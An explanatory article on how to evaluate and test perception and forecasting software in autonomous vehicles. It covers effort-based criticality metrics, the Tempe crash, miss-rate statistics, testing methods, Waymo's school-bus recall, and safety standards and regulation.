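*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a formula that accounts for the car's speed and scores false alarms and misses separately, in physical units. The formula would fit the Tempe crash with one change.

For a false alarm, the score is the speed the car would lose by braking for it. In one recording, a tracker reported a phantom object about 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking needed was gentle, but over the 19 seconds it would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, or 16 mph.

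For a miss, the score is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any time while the miss lasted. If the object is not moving along the road, the braking needed at speed v and distance d, with a reaction time t, is:

a = v² / (2(d − vt))

Kaul and colleagues set t to 0.3 seconds and cap the result at 10 m/s². On two public datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. mAP would have given those errors the same weight as the dangerous ones.

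The formula counts an object as missed only if no detection matches it, so Herzberg might not count as missed. It needs to treat her as missed until the software forecasts a conflict. At 4.2 seconds before impact, when a straight-line forecast could have predicted the collision, the formula gives 2.7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, when ATG's software recognised the emergency, the result is 11.3 m/s². That is above the cap, so the encounter gets the worst possible score even though it passes a detection test.

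Testing perception against requirements that cover a period of time can reveal the kind of unstable classification that led to the late forecast in Tempe. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a logical language for writing such requirements so that a computer can check them against recorded data. Their first example, prompted by the Tempe crash, requires the software to classify every new object within one second and then keep the same class until the object disappears. If this is too strict, a developer could instead require the right class in four frames out of five.

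Another requirement limits how far the probability of an object's class may drop within two seconds. Checking for such drops could reveal an unstable classification before the label changes.

ATG's software broke the first requirement repeatedly, beginning with the change from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact. The check needs no human labels because it compares the software's output only with its own earlier output, so a company could run it on every mile its cars have driven. But it depends on the tracker correctly linking successive detections of the same object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects by overlapping outlines when the identities assigned by the tracker are unreliable.

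A stable label can still be wrong. If the software had called Herzberg a vehicle throughout, it would have met the requirement for a stable label and still predicted that she would follow the left lane. Developers can catch such errors by comparing each forecast with where the object went. A forecast that Herzberg would stand still was wrong by 1.7 metres after one second and by more than 4 metres after two and a half. This check doesn't need human labels either, because later detections show where the object went.

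### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

Most of these metrics are open-loop: the software processes recorded data, and its output doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the software drives, usually in a simulator, so one error can lead to others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the two kinds of result for eight driving systems. It tests planned driving instead of detection alone, but open-loop tests of either can't show how one error leads to others.

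Traditional open-loop measures, which record how far the planned path strays from the one a human drove, had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. A newer open-loop score that includes safety had a correlation of 0.90. But the part of that score that measures collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, because most systems scored near the maximum. With eight systems, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance. The best single predictor was how much progress the car made along its route.

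If every system avoids nearly all collisions in ordinary recordings, the collision score cannot distinguish the systems that would handle a rare hazard, such as an unusual pedestrian. Testing on harder recordings would help more than a better scoring formula.

Liao and colleagues and Tanaka and colleagues also rely on correlations from simulators, not from real crashes. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth investigating, but say the scores do not replace closed-loop safety testing.

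### How much testing is enough?

If software misses a hazard with probability p, the chance that it detects the hazard in all of n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the miss rate, which is about 3/n for large n. After 300 encounters without a miss, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 1 percent.

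ATG's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If none of those trips had ended in a collision with a pedestrian, the rule of three would put the risk of one below 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000 trips. But most trips included no hazard like Herzberg, so this figure doesn't measure how well the cars handled such hazards.

If one trip in 10,000 involved someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, ATG's cars would have met only five such people. Detecting all five would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 45 percent (calculated with the exact formula because the sample is so small). The table shows how much driving it would take to establish a lower miss rate, assuming that each trip is one 11.2-mile lap. For comparison, it includes a fleet driving two million miles a week, the figure NHTSA reported for Waymo in October 2025.

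| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss | Trips needed | Time for a fleet driving 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 30 | 300,000 | 12 days |
| 1 percent | 300 | 3 million | 4 months |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 30 million | 3 years |

A single miss raises the number of encounters required by more than half, to about 470 for a rate of 1 percent. Few developers would leave their software unchanged for three years, and a change can reset the count because encounters with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

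The calculation also depends on what counts as a miss. A wrong forecast may not lead to a collision if the pedestrian stops or the operator takes over. If ATG had kept logs of its cars' routine encounters with jaywalkers and compared its forecasts with where those people went, it might have found the missing goal without anyone being hurt. Counting wrong forecasts instead of collisions would have given it far more evidence from the same 50,000 trips.

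### Roads, tracks, recordings and simulators

Developers can get more encounters with a rare hazard by creating or reusing them, but each method leaves something out.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on public roads | Includes hazards nobody thought of | Rare encounters take millions of miles |
| Staged tests on a track | Real sensors and a chosen hazard | Dummies may not look or move like people |
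| Replay of sensor recordings | Compares two versions on identical data | The recording cannot respond when the car brakes |
| Simulation | Allows thousands of variations | Simulated sensor data may be too clean |

A track is the best place to find out whether the sensors and classifier can handle an unusual object, as in Thatcham's test with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A team that completed one run every ten minutes would finish 300 runs in 50 hours, whereas encountering the hazard 300 times on the road would take 3 million trips. The team should vary the clothing, the lighting, the speed and the load on the bicycle, because repeating an identical run 300 times would reveal little.

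Testers can base staged scenarios on real crashes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the one in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and she reported minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but a tester can use its details of the speed, the layout and where the girl was hidden from view.

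Replay is well suited to testing forecasts. Once the new software brakes, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would detect, because the real car carried on. The data up to that moment is still valid, so replay can show when the software first predicts a conflict. ATG's simulation with its later software was useful for this reason, although it covered only one encounter.

Simulation is better for testing what happens after the car starts to brake, such as whether the pedestrian gets clear or the car behind stops in time. Philion and colleagues warned in 2020 that simulators gave biased estimates of real driving. Simulated variations of the same recordings also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If a developer turns 30 recordings of people pushing bicycles into 3,000 simulated scenes and the system misses none, the 3/n rule does not put the miss rate below 0.1 percent.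 The scenes share whatever is unusual about the original 30 people, so the real bound may be closer to 10 percent.

### A remedy needs its own test

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a fix can look complete before anyone has shown that it works. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for one.

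According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars could stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. Detection was therefore probably not the main problem, and a car that stopped would have passed a test that ended at that point.

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December 2025 and said it believed its recent software updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It declined a request from Texas officials to suspend service around schools. By then, the Austin school district had already counted five violations that occurred after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to a district letter described by The Robot Report. The NTSB reports further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026,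 which it is investigating.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

The software may not be the only cause of a failure. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A test of the software alone would not have included that operator.

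Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue the ticket, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered in those months would be more informative.

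Suppose the old software illegally passed one stopped bus in 1,000. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 30,000 to be as confident that it was below one in 10,000. Waymo can find out much sooner that a fix has not solved the problem. A few violations within weeks of an update are enough, even if they cannot show whether violations have become less common.

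### Testing a changed threshold or filter

A developer who raises a score threshold or adds a filter to reduce false alarms could run these checks before releasing it:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list every object that only the old version reported. Have a person review those in or near the car's path.
2. Report the results separately for unusual hazards, such as people pushing things or lying in the road, and give the number of encounters in each group.
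3. Record when the software first forecasts each conflict, and compare this with the last moment at which the car could have stopped.
4. Search the logs for labels that keep changing and for forecasts that do not match where the object went.
5. Stage the hazards whose scores fell most, in the dark as well as in daylight, at the highest speed at which the car will drive.
6. Count misses and false alarms on the same data, and decide how much worse a miss is before looking at the results.
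7. Keep the incident that prompted the change as a permanent test, with variations. After release, count encounters as well as failures.

In Tempe, ATG's software would have failed the third check by a second, and the fourth would have flagged both the changing labels and the wrong forecasts. The first would probably have found no problem, because the software never stopped reporting Herzberg.

### What standards and regulators require

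The main safety standards leave the amount of testing to the developer. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe for its intended use. It sets no maximum miss rate and no minimum number of test miles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a failure to recognise an object, and calls for developers to look for dangerous situations they do not yet know about. A developer that followed either standard would have had to consider pedestrians crossing midblock, whom ATG expected its cars to encounter. US law does not generally require automated vehicles to meet either standard.

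US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA relies heavily on defect investigations and recalls, as it did with Waymo. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles instead requires advance approval, based on tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing automated vehicles on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate whether their safeguards were adequate. These assessments were voluntary at the time. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but these reports provide evidence only after a crash. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary national programme for reviewing automated vehicles.

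The NTSB also asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test and to include a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. It asked ATG to finish setting up a safety management system, about a year before Uber announced ATG's sale to Aurora.

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. The self-assessments it recommended in 2019 were for systems still under test. However, the two open cases listed in its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* as of April 2026, the school buses in Austin and the child in Santa Monica, both involve cars from Waymo's robotaxi fleet.
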